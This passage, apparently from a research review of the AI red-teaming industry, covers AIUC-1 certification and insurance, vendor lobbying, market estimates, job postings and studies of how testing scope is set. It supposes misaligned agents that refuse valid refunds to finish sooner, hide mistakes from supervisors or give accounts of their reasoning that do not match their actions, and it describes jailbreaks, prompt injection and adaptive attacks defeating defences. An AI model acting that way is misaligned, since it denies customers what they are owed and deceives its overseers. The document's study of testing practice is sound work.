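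| Misaligned agents | Mostly as agents under attack | Mostly as agents under attack | One example with no attacker | Possibly, as behaviour outside company policy |
| Catastrophic misuse | In passing | Not in the summaries | Not named | Not named |

In Check Point's example with no attacker, a coding assistant changes files in a way its user did not intend, which is a small-scale case of misalignment. But Check Point defines red teaming as finding out what happens when someone actively tries to make a system do the wrong thing. A tester who follows that definition might never test the assistant on an ordinary task.

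Embarrassment is only part of how the list of harms has changed. According to Check Point, early discussions of AI security focused on bad outputs, but for agents the more important question is what an attacker can get them to do. A hijacked agent can move money or delete records, which does more harm than an insulting reply. The arrival of agents explains this change at least as well as fear of regulators does.

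### A standard tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025, combines testing with a certificate and insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compares this to car crash tests, which independent bodies run. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," he told Fortune (2025). OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo goes against this principle of independent testing.

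To get a certificate under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, a business has outside auditors check its controls, and AIUC tests the product. In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs introduced insurance for its agents based on this certificate, which required more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the July 2026 version of the standard. It calls for adversarial testing and four other kinds of outside test at least every three months, plus another for any further risks the customer defines:

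- harmful outputs, including angry replies, offensive content, bias, deception and high-risk advice;
- outputs outside the product's purpose, such as a shop's chatbot discussing politics;
- invented facts;
- tool calls, in which an agent might act without authority, read restricted data or make decisions beyond its remit.

The standard treats catastrophic misuse differently. It has separate requirements for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence it recommends is the test results of the company that developed the underlying model. A bank can therefore satisfy this part of the standard by submitting the developer's report. Monitoring the bank's own product for attempts at catastrophic misuse is optional.

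Misaligned agents get more attention, although AIUC-1 treats them as a reliability problem. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. A bank would restrict the agent to approved tools and amounts, and an outside tester would check whether it could exceed them. The restriction works whether a thief tricked the agent or the agent made the mistake on its own. Neither the restriction nor the test would reveal an agent that stayed within its limits while pursuing the wrong aim, for instance by refusing valid refunds to finish its work sooner.

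The insurance covers losses from invented facts, leaked data, intellectual property disputes, defamatory output and faulty tool actions, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter about start-ups. Most of these also appear in the tests, presumably because an insurer wants to measure what it might have to pay for. AIUC-1's *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, a summary for Latin American companies, includes "protecting brand reputation" under safety.

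The insurance depends on the tests, so someone loses money if the tests miss a covered fault. That is a reason to make the tests hard, but only for harms the policy covers. AIUC also runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, and it earns more if more companies want one. The auditors have products to sell too, and BSI, the British standards body, markets its part of the AIUC-1 audit as a way for companies to "demonstrate" that their agents are safe, secure and reliable.

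### How sellers help to write the rules

Sellers also help write the rules that create demand for their services. HackerOne commented on drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and recommended red teaming, bug bounties and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Booth and Woolslayer's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, a post on HackerOne's blog, says the final text reflects many of the company's recommendations. The post then matches parts of the Code to HackerOne's services and invites developers to get in touch.

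This shows that HackerOne tried to influence the Code, but not that it succeeded. More than 1,000 interested parties commented, and AI developers were already using red teams and bug bounties. HackerOne also had relevant experience, and its advice could be good even if the company profited from it. Its recommendations concerned security, so they favoured protection from attackers over testing chatbots for rudeness.

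The blog post also blurs two meanings of red teaming. Booth and Woolslayer list "frequent red teaming" among the Code's requirements and give HackerOne's searches for weaknesses in AI models as an example. But in the Code, the phrase refers to break-ins that test a developer's own security, so a reader who knew only the blog post could easily buy the wrong test.

AIUC was more open about its interests in its comments to the Financial Stability Board. It disclosed that it profits from outside assessments and said its recommendations were vendor-neutral for that reason. It proposed that independent staff or qualified outsiders review high-risk uses of AI in banks, and that a supplier's certificate alone should not be enough. The proposal would create work for AIUC and its competitors. AIUC also warned that relying on a few testing firms could produce "correlated false confidence," a risk that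 would also apply to its own standard if that standard became popular.

Demand can also come from private contracts. OWASP cites Microsoft's copyright commitment, a promise to protect customers against some copyright claims over AI output, as a scheme that requires red teaming. Under Microsoft's terms, start-ups must test for security, copyright problems and abusive content, among other harms. They have a financial reason to comply even where no law requires testing.

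### How large is the market?

Nobody outside the industry can say with much confidence what companies get when they buy AI red teaming. Vectra AI repeats an estimate from Growth Market Reports that AI red-teaming services earned $1.43 billion in 2024 and will earn $4.8 billion in 2029, growing by 28.6 per cent a year. At that rate, they would earn about $5.0 billion in 2029. Rounding or a different starting point might explain the gap, but there are larger problems.

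It is hard to estimate how much companies spend on AI red teaming, partly because the total depends on what counts as red teaming. An analyst could include or leave out Mandiant's work on a bank's database, F5's blocking software and AIUC's certificates. Private firms also rarely publish their revenue, and large vendors sell testing as part of a package. After Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, it became harder for outsiders to tell how much customers were paying for the tests.

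Two rough checks suggest that the estimate, if it is right at all, uses a broad definition. At Forrester's prices, $1.43 billion would pay for between 7,150 and 57,200 tests in a year. Buyers reportedly paid a total of $980 million for Protect AI, Lakera and CalypsoAI, which is less than the market's supposed revenue for 2024, even though buyers often pay several times a young software company's annual revenue. Either those three firms had a small share of the market, or the estimate counts a great deal of other work.

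Vectra AI's page has other errors. It dates GPT-5's release to January 2026, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. It also gives August 2026 as the deadline for full compliance with the EU AI Act, parts of which the EU has since postponed. The purchases in the table are better evidence of growth because the buyers were spending their own money.

### Is it theatre?

Some people in the industry share Feffer and colleagues' worry about "security theater." *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater* comes from a developer who built automated testing tools at Giskard and admits to having marketed them as red teaming. The developer says companies commonly run a fixed set of hostile prompts against a model, collect the answers and produce a nice report. In computer security, the equivalent is called a vulnerability scan. Calling it red teaming gives it the prestige of work in which a team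 spends weeks studying one target.

In Mandiant's case, such a scan would not have tested whether an outsider could rewrite the chat history, because all 5,000 of its prompts are typed into the chat window. Testing that required someone to look at how that bank's software worked.

Fixed catalogues can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. *What AI Red Teaming Looks Like Outside the Lab* (Vorbrich and Berger, 2026) cites joint work by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on published defences whose originally reported attack success rates were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, as real attackers do, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

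Vorbrich and Berger also criticise one-off tests. They write that a typical company learns how its model behaved on one day, in situations its own staff imagined and with hypothetical users. They claim that every company whose AI security failures made headlines in the past year had a red-teaming programme, but they offer no evidence. Their employer, Alice, sells continuous testing, so it gains if customers decide that a single test is inadequate. The criticism is still sound, because a single test can't cover tools that a company connects afterwards.

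Forrester tells security managers to justify the expense of red teaming by citing the embarrassment it avoids, customers who want safety reports and regulators who demand governance. Red teaming bought for these reasons can still be useful. A tester whom the bank hired to prevent embarrassment can discover that strangers are able to change customers' accounts, and without the fear of embarrassment the bank might not have hired anyone. Even the developer from Giskard thinks everybody should run a cheap scan as a first step.

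Tests for corporate customers may also have more power to delay a product than the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, none of which stopped a release. Promptfoo's founders say adversarial tests were holding up releases at large companies. Some of those delays may have been over paperwork, but a customer can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor fixes a fault.

Records can also make repairs more likely. AIUC suggests that a bank's file on a high-risk system should include each finding, its severity, the repair, the retest, any exceptions with their expiry dates, and who approved the launch. That person would find it hard to claim later that nobody knew about the fault. AIUC also recommends logging what an agent did instead of relying on the model's account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. Such logs would help anyone investigating a misaligned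 agent.

The last part of the defence is that deployers can't test for everything. It would be wasteful, and possibly dangerous, for a hundred banks to question the same model about pathogens, so it makes sense to leave that work to the model's developer, as AIUC-1 largely does. The arrangement fails if the developer never ran the tests, or if the bank trains the model further and weakens its safeguards. In either case, the bank's file may look complete without describing the product customers use.

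That argument excuses a bank from testing for pathogens, but not from testing its own agent for misalignment. AIUC points out that an assessment of the underlying model can't show whether a company properly controls the system it built. The bank could give the agent a few hundred routine refund requests, with no attacker involved, and check how it handled each one. This would require no rare expertise and could be done in the same three weeks as the jailbreaks.

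## What do job advertisements say AI red teamers do?

Employers who advertise for AI red teamers mostly want people to attack a model or product as a hostile user would, by jailbreaking it, hijacking its agents or getting it to help with a cyberattack. Some employers who hire by the hour also want tests for bias and harmful content. Of the eight advertisements compared below, one concerns highly autonomous AI, and none clearly includes testing whether a system misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. Labour statistics can't yet show whether employers used to want something different, because the published figures cover much broader groups of jobs.

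### What postings can show

A job advertisement is better evidence of what an employer tells candidates than of what the person hired will do. CSET's *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity* points out that a skill listed in a posting isn't necessarily a firm requirement. Some employers describe an ideal candidate, fail to find one and hire someone else. One posting can also lead to several hires or none.

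Official statistics offer little help with a new occupation. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, searched the US government's list of 923 occupations and found no entry for a machine-learning engineer or an AI ethics manager, let alone anything more specialised. Researchers therefore search job postings for keywords, but this introduces errors. When CSET searched by groups of skills, it got many unrelated jobs. Job sites also copy one another's postings, so researchers could count the same job more than once. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, for example, appeared on the company's own page and on at least four other sites.

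### AI skills in security jobs

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that employers asked for AI skills in 28.5 per cent of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2 per cent a year earlier. Cybersecurity postings as a whole grew by 9.5 per cent over the same period, so the number that included AI skills rose by roughly 120 per cent. The figures come from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

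Those jobs may include very few red team jobs, because "AI skills" covers using AI as well as attacking it. The consortium's main example is the analyst who used to sort security alerts by hand and now supervises AI agents that sort them. Its list of the eight most common security roles includes governance, risk and compliance analysts, with 6 per cent of postings, but not red teamers.

The consortium comes closer with a narrower group, the security postings it tagged as involving AI agents. Of these, 27 per cent asked for AI red teaming, about half as many as asked for automation in Python and slightly more than the 24 per cent that asked for model governance and evaluation. Employers therefore recognise red teaming as a skill, but nobody can turn 27 per cent into a number of jobs without knowing how many postings carried the tag. A security engineering job with one week of red teaming a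 year would also count the same as a full-time red teaming job.

### New titles and what they pay

In September 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, screened 10,643 job postings for a careers guide and described ten AI security roles (SANS Institute, 2026). Employers were hiring under four of the titles, including AI Red Team Engineer and AI Governance and Security Risk Lead. Five more were existing security jobs with AI duties added, and the last was work that no employer had yet named.

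An earlier SANS list, from July 2025, did not include an AI red teamer. The closest role, the "AI Offensive Orchestrator," used AI agents to attack ordinary networks. SANS Institute based that list on conference talks, expert discussions and course development, and only the second on job postings, so the difference between them doesn't show that the occupation appeared in the intervening fourteen months.

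ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports SANS pay figures of up to $220,000 for an AI red team specialist and $240,000 for an AI governance, risk and compliance lead. The 9 per cent gap probably means very little, because a lead is normally more senior than a specialist and the red team figure is a maximum.

In SANS's survey of 947 security managers and recruiters, 95 per cent said that regulation affected their hiring, up from 40 per cent a year before (SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026)). This is limited evidence of compliance demand for AI red teaming, because the rules they named most often were general cybersecurity rules rather than AI laws: the EU's NIS2 directive, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors and the EU's DORA regulation for financial firms. The 55-point rise is also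 suspiciously large, and might partly reflect a change in who answered or in how SANS put the question.

The SANS survey shows that companies are hiring people to govern AI. Among organisations that had added roles, 30 per cent had hired AI governance analysts and 34 per cent had hired AI security specialists. The main results give no separate figure for red teamers. SANS sells courses for most of these careers, so it benefits when people believe that demand is booming.

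### The 640 postings

The boldest claims about AI red team hiring are based on a small sample of job postings. Security Careers Help (2026), a careers website, analysed 640 cybersecurity postings from the first quarter of 2026 and classed 35 as AI red teaming or adversarial testing. From these it concluded that AI red teaming had grown from nothing to one of the largest specialities in under two years. Another page on the site describes it as a bigger hiring category than security operations centre (SOC) analysts, who watch a company's systems for signs of attack.

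The website states that its search terms favoured leadership and AI jobs, and the consortium's figures give a rough idea of the effect. SOC analysts made up 12 per cent of the consortium's postings, while security operations jobs of all kinds made up less than 3 per cent of the website's, or 17 postings. At the consortium's rate, 640 postings would include about 77 SOC analysts, more than twice the number of AI red teamers. Even this comparison overstates how common AI red teamers are, because a search that favours AI jobs inflates their number too.

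A single quarter's postings can't show growth either, and they are weak evidence about pay. The website gives an average salary of $130,000 for the 35 jobs, but only 65 per cent of all its postings disclosed a salary, so the average may be based on about 23 jobs.

Only one of the 640 job titles, "Principal Engineer – AI Red Teaming Platform & Compliance Architect," combined AI with compliance work. If companies were hiring red teamers mainly to satisfy auditors, more titles might mention compliance. But titles are weak evidence, because a security engineer's job description can include compliance duties that don't appear in the title.

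### How companies absorb AI duties

The best evidence on whether employers add AI work to existing jobs comes from privacy, a neighbouring profession. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) collected 2,254 American postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025 and kept the 1,143 that had a privacy-related title and described real privacy duties. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51 per cent of these postings, but only 68 titles (6 per cent) contained "AI." Employers had often added AI work to an existing job, as in the title "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance."

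The researchers then used software to group the postings by their wording. This produced 18 themes, and three researchers agreed on a label for each. AI appeared in several themes, combined with risk monitoring in one, legal work on products in another and data governance in a third. Compliance and risk themes accounted for about 49 per cent of all postings, and engineering themes for under 6 per cent.

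These postings are about privacy, and Yener and colleagues don't claim to have measured red teaming. The 51 per cent figure comes from matching words, so it could include postings in which a company merely describes itself as a leader in artificial intelligence. The study does show that employers spread a new AI responsibility across existing jobs, including those of lawyers, analysts and managers. SANS found much the same in security, where half of its ten roles were old jobs with new duties. If deployers treat AI testing this way, much of the work that compliance demand creates will never appear under the title "AI red teamer."

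### Eight advertisements

Individual advertisements describe the work in more detail but give a narrower view of the field. The eight below are not a representative sample, so percentages calculated from them would be misleading. None comes from a bank or a consultancy, which is a serious gap because those employers have the most obvious reasons to hire for compliance.

Four of the advertisements are from frontier developers. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which protects the company's products from abuse, advertised much the same job twice, in *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) and *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's third advertisement is the autonomy post that many sites copied. The fourth is OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, a job in cybersecurity. Gray Swan, a security start-up that tests models for the leading laboratories, advertised for a *Red Team Engineer*.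 The other three offer hourly work: Handshake's *AI Red Teamer, Cybersecurity*, Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) and Alignerr's *AI Red Team Analyst*.

| Employer and job | Date | Harms or failures named | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Safeguards (staff level) | January 2026 | Account manipulation, payment fraud, abuse of product features | $300,000–405,000 a year |
| Anthropic, Safeguards | July 2026 | The same, plus jailbreaks and prompt injection | $320,000–405,000 a year |
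| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy) | March 2026 | Hostile use of autonomous, self-improving AI | $320,000–850,000 a year |
| OpenAI, cyber | No date | Help for cyberattackers, jailbreaks, hijacked agents, needless refusals | $198,000–320,000 a year, plus equity |
| Gray Swan | No date | Prompt injection, attacks through tools, exploitation of agents | $110,000–185,000 a year, plus bonus and equity |
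| Handshake, cyber | No date | Working malware, software exploits, stolen passwords, step-by-step attack guidance | $65–125 an hour |
| Claru | January 2026 | Harmful content, jailbreaks, leaks of personal data, bias | $35–45 an hour |
| Alignerr | No date | Jailbreaks, "safety violations," bias, breaches of policy | Hourly, no rate given |

(Claru's page actually prints the rate as "$3545/hr," presumably because a dash went missing.)

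Nearly every entry assumes an attacker. Anthropic's autonomy post comes closest to being about misalignment, since the team studies self-improving and highly autonomous systems. The engineer would build "model organisms" of such systems, which are AI systems deliberately given a worrying property so that researchers can study it safely. But Anthropic frames the central question as how to defend against a world in which such systems "may be used adversarially," which is partly a question about misuse.

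None of the eight jobs is about biological weapons, though laboratories may well advertise for virologists under another title. The advertisements cover serious cyberattacks in detail. OpenAI wants someone who can tell a mere breach of policy from behaviour that gives a real attacker more than other tools already offer. Handshake wants contractors who can judge whether malicious code from a model would run, how much work it still needs and what sort of attacker it would help. In Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study, the researchers couldn't tell whether the answers about bombs would work, and these two jobs exist to settle that kind of question.

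The advertisements barely mention legal compliance. Alignerr asks testers to check outputs for "policy compliance" and OpenAI mentions "policy adherence," but both phrases seem to refer to the developer's own rules about what a model should say. The scarcity of legal references is weak evidence against the complaint about corporate money, since an employer has no reason to tell candidates which law or customer led it to create the job.

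The two Safeguards advertisements describe the duties in almost the same words, but their requirements differ. In January, Anthropic asked for experience in penetration testing, red teaming or application security, and treated experience with AI security as a bonus. By July, it also required experience of jailbreaking models and of finding prompt injection in large agent systems. The requirements became more specific to AI within six months, and the spread of agents is a more likely explanation than any regulation. However, the January advertisement was for a more senior grade, and two advertisements from one team are too few to show a trend.

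### Salaried specialists and hourly testers

The salaried jobs go to people who design attacks and build the tools to run them. Anthropic's Safeguards engineers devise attacks that chain several weaknesses, then work with product and policy staff on the fixes. Claru's testers work through a list of known kinds of failure in sessions of three or four hours, and log each attempt for the laboratory's safety team. They have some influence over the priorities, which are updated at a weekly review of the main findings.

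Pay varies widely. A Claru tester working the longest usual week, five four-hour sessions, would earn $700 to $900, or $35,000 to $45,000 over 50 weeks. That is roughly a ninth of the salary for the July Safeguards job, though for about half the hours.

Handshake's job doesn't fit this division. It is contract work, but it requires professional security experience, and 2,000 hours at its rates would pay $130,000 to $250,000, which overlaps with the salaries at Gray Swan and OpenAI. These jobs therefore seem to differ in the expertise they require at least as much as in the type of contract. Even Claru and Alignerr ask for some knowledge of security, so "prompt tester" understates the skills they want.

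The contractors lack job security. Handshake says it pays about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people for all its AI data work, or at most about $2,000 each on average, which suggests that most of them work part-time or irregularly. Gig platforms such as MTurk and Prolific are a tier below, and red teamers there earn a fee per task and often start with less expertise, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025).

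The work can also be unpleasant, since it involves imagining and reading harmful material for hours. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) draws on other professions with similar strains and argues that precarious contracts, limited healthcare benefits and silence about the work, possibly because of non-disclosure agreements, make it hard to protect testers' mental health. It recommends ending the more precarious arrangements, partly in the expectation that better-supported testers will find more problems.

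### A dataset that could measure change

Rismani and Moon searched three job sites every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, added postings from specialist mailing lists, and coded 79 advertisements by hand. A student separately coded a tenth of them as a check. Rismani and Moon also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs, because advertisements may not match the work. They wanted to describe the occupation, so they combined the two years of data.

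To measure a shift in red teaming, researchers would need archived advertisements from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. SANS plans to update its guide quarterly, but a series starting in September 2026 is too late. Researchers would have to use the same search terms each quarter, including "evaluation," "adversarial testing" and "trust and safety" as well as "red team," to avoid mistaking a new label for new work. Two people would code each advertisement for the harms it names, the type of employer, the form of contract and any mention of laws, auditors or customers.

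Even then, the results could be misread. Suppose that 10 of 20 advertisements mentioned catastrophic risk in 2022, and 60 of 400 did in 2026. The share would have fallen from 50 to 15 per cent, while the number of such advertisements rose sixfold. A critic could cite the falling share and a laboratory the rising number, but neither would show whether anyone had abandoned the work. Researchers would have to follow the same employers and people from year to year to find that out.

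The dates of job advertisements could help to identify what is driving hiring. If compliance demand is driving it, advertisements should change first at companies that a new law covers, around the time the law takes effect. If AI agents are driving it, advertisements should change wherever companies adopt agents, even at companies that no law covers.

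## Who decides what gets tested, and what is left out?

Interview studies report that managers, clients and regulators often decide what red teamers test, and that many testers take their definition of harm from datasets other people built. Experiments published in 2026 show that changing a red team's instructions changes how often its attacks succeed. A law or a customer could therefore plausibly change what red teaming finds, but none of this research shows that companies' legal worries have done so.

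### Orders from above

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included testers at technology companies, staff of firms that test for clients, university researchers and a product manager. More than half had done the work for less than a year. These interviews are thin evidence of how common a practice is, but the interviewees were unusually frank about who sets the limits on testing.

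One participant tested a social media platform's bot that comments on users' posts. His team of four divided up a list of keywords, and each member watched for a different set. They discussed only the assigned words, he said, and had no broader goal. Another participant, an expert in crisis management, helped test a chatbot for a government project. He received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot could pass that test while giving dangerous advice in words that weren't on the list.

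This is the most direct evidence that a regulator's demands can determine what a test covers. The same may not be true in Europe or the United States, where AI laws rarely give companies anything as specific as a list of forbidden words.

Managers also limited tests for reasons unrelated to regulators. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team attacked weather-forecasting software and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. Leaders ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Eleven participants described red teaming that started only after the software was built, when a serious finding meant expensive changes and a late launch.

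An engineer at an online shop said her company thought regulators were unlikely to single out one company when violations were common, so it would avoid being the least compliant on safety but would "aim to be the second least." If other companies think the same way, how much testing they do for regulators depends partly on what the least compliant competitor does. This is only one engineer's account, though, and she also said that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders care less about security anyway.

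Ren and colleagues also found that testers could narrow their own work. Those who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for the faults that training would suggest. One manager assumed the engineers had fixed any attack already documented online and told a red team to skip those attacks, which meant the team would miss any that still worked.

### Arguments that win resources

At American companies, outside demand can affect testing less directly. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, including engineers, product managers and researchers. The interviewees had little authority over products. They could get changes made by arguing that a problem might break a rule or make the product worse, but these arguments didn't work for other concerns. They also had trouble explaining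 speculative harms to product teams.

Suppose a tester at a bank proposes two tests of an AI agent that helps with loans. One would check whether the agent treats older applicants worse, and the other whether it hides its mistakes from the employee who supervises it. The tester can cite a law to justify the first test, but for the second has to persuade a manager to worry about something that may never have happened at the bank. The manager can approve the first and postpone the second without having an opinion about misalignment.

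This example is an inference, since Ahlawat and colleagues studied ethics work in general, not red teaming. Their findings are also a reason for caution in blaming compliance. Without the law, the manager might have rejected both tests. Outside demand can therefore make legal risks a larger share of the work without reducing the rest.

### Borrowed definitions of harm

Researchers who build tests make similar choices even without a client. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study excluded work on security exploits and code, so it can't show whether testers neglect those subjects.

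Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, and usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One took most of his prompts from material about illegal acts, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same few in different words. A third, who was building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people in the United States.

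Convenience also influenced what was tested. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested single prompts, although some said a model might refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions and then supply them over a longer conversation. Several relied on other AI models to judge the replies because there were too many for people to read. One participant said judging instructions for poison gas required a professional, but none of the participants had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

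Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that current red teaming covers "narrow slices of AI risk," those that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. This claim comes from their review of earlier research and their interviews didn't test it, so it supports the complaint about corporate money less strongly than it seems to. The participants' answers fit the part about measurement best, since many judged their work by how often attacks succeeded. One studied whether models met the requirements of the EU AI Act, and a few became interested after seeing users share jailbreaks online, but most cited technical reasons or curiosity about the new chatbots.

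### Do the instructions change the result?

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a causal test. (Feffer also led the 2024 comparison of six early exercises.) A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a problem is presented. The study tested whether a red team's instructions have a similar effect.

A review of 228 earlier exercises and methods found that their instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, the harm they named, whether they defined it, and how much time testers had. Of the 228, 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. Anthropic simply asked its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly," while some instructions for automated attackers ran to more than 500 words. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

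The researchers then ran simulations, starting with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the South Korean university KAIST and Britain's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for every combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the target was only that category in the broadest version, loss of life in the next, and step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin in the most specific.

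An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and revised them based on the target's replies. The researchers tested the prompts on five models that anyone can download, making 22,500 attacks in total. After removing failed responses, they had 20,812 results. Another AI model scored each reply out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad category | Narrower category | One specific harm |
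|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More specific instructions made attacks less successful for autonomy and physical harm, but the most specific version worked best for psychological harm. Against GLM-5.2, the best-protected of the five models, 13.9 per cent of attacks based on the broad request for physical harm succeeded, compared with about 5 per cent of those based on the two narrower requests. Naming a notorious danger seems to have triggered the model's refusals.

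Feffer and colleagues used a statistical model to compare how much different choices affected an attack's success. A typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical difference between target models multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17 per cent success rate to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. The kind of harm testers looked for mattered nearly as much as the model they attacked. Neither effect is very large, and the full statistical model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in results.

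Other features of the instructions also went with different results:

- With examples of harmful behaviour, 21.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4 per cent without.
- With an explicit definition of the harm, 15.1 per cent succeeded, compared with 18.7 per cent without.
- Medium-length instructions did worst, at 14.9 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent for short ones and 19.2 per cent for long ones.

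These differences are weaker evidence because the researchers assigned only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original documents, and the researchers measured length afterwards, so some other feature of those documents could explain the results. However, the main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as the target.

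The experiment used AI agents as attackers and did not compare instructions written for an auditor with instructions written for a safety researcher, which is the comparison that matters most for the complaint about corporate money. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of people the same chatbot and the same three weeks, but a different sponsor's brief, and comparing what they find.

The results still show why a report that finds no harms should include the instructions testers were given. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed." The results also suggest a possible problem with paying for successful attacks, although the researchers didn't study payment. A seller who wants to show a customer many successful attacks would do better to look for psychological harm than to spend time on ricin.

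### Whose idea of harm?

Gillespie and colleagues ask whose values decide which outputs are harmful. AI companies often say in public that their models will produce harmful content, but rarely explain how they decided what counts as harmful. Gillespie and colleagues compare AI companies with early social media companies, whose moderators worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down." Those companies relied on their own employees' judgment and often underestimated the harm to women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. User complaints and critical press coverage pushed them to act, and have pushed AI companies too.

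This is an argument from analogy, but it identifies a cause of narrow testing that doesn't depend on the law. A team of engineers can miss a harm because none of them has experienced it. Some of the testers in China were also vague about whom they were protecting. One said teenagers, another said people who easily believe others, and a third said only her platform's customers.

Gillespie and colleagues also think that many red teams worry too much about "ungrounded, existential risks" and too little about present harms, which is the opposite of the complaint about corporate money. They give no figures, and critics on the other side usually don't either. Both complaints could be partly right if they are about different companies.

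Red teaming can harm the people who do it. A tester may have to pretend to be a human trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan, and read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause trauma from the material and moral injury, which is the distress of acting against one's own moral code. They also doubt claims that an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people may avoid therapy for fear of stigma or losing work.

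At one company covered in Ren's interviews, men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Red teamers often had little power to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who were badly placed to insist on tests the client hadn't ordered.

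### The model and everything around it

Majumdar and colleagues think testers leave out most of the system, whatever harm they are testing for. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which attacks the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines every stage of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

Macro-level red teaming of a bank's chatbot would begin before anyone wrote code. The red team would ask whether the bank needs AI for this job, who might lose from it, and what the chatbot must never be able to do. During design, it would ask how the chatbot signals uncertainty and whether staff could oversee it in practice. A jailbreak test three weeks before launch comes too late for most of these questions. Majumdar works for an AI vendor, Vijil, but the argument also follows from the older military idea that a red team should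 question the plan.

The argument supports neither side in the dispute over catastrophic risk. A laboratory that asks its model thousands of questions about pathogens is testing for a grave harm, but still at the micro level. It learns little about whether staff would notice a customer working on a weapon, or whether a thief could copy the model. Commercial tests are sometimes broader. For example, both serious weaknesses that Mandiant's team found were in the software around a bank's model. Corporate customers may therefore pay for tests that cover fewer kinds of harm but more of the system.

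### How employers came to define compliance

Research on workplace discrimination describes in detail how companies can shape the laws they have to obey. Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, set out a theory of this process in the book *Working Law* (2016). She called it legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

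The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't specify which procedures employers needed. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how employers set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, partly to show that they took the law seriously. Other employers copied these measures until they became normal. Lawyers assured clients that the measures would protect them in court, then made the same argument to judges.

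Some managers also replaced the goal of ending discrimination with "diversity," which could include differences in how people dressed, and treated racism as a clash of personalities. Edelman calls this managerialization. Finally, judges began to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence that an employer hadn't discriminated, without asking whether the procedure worked.

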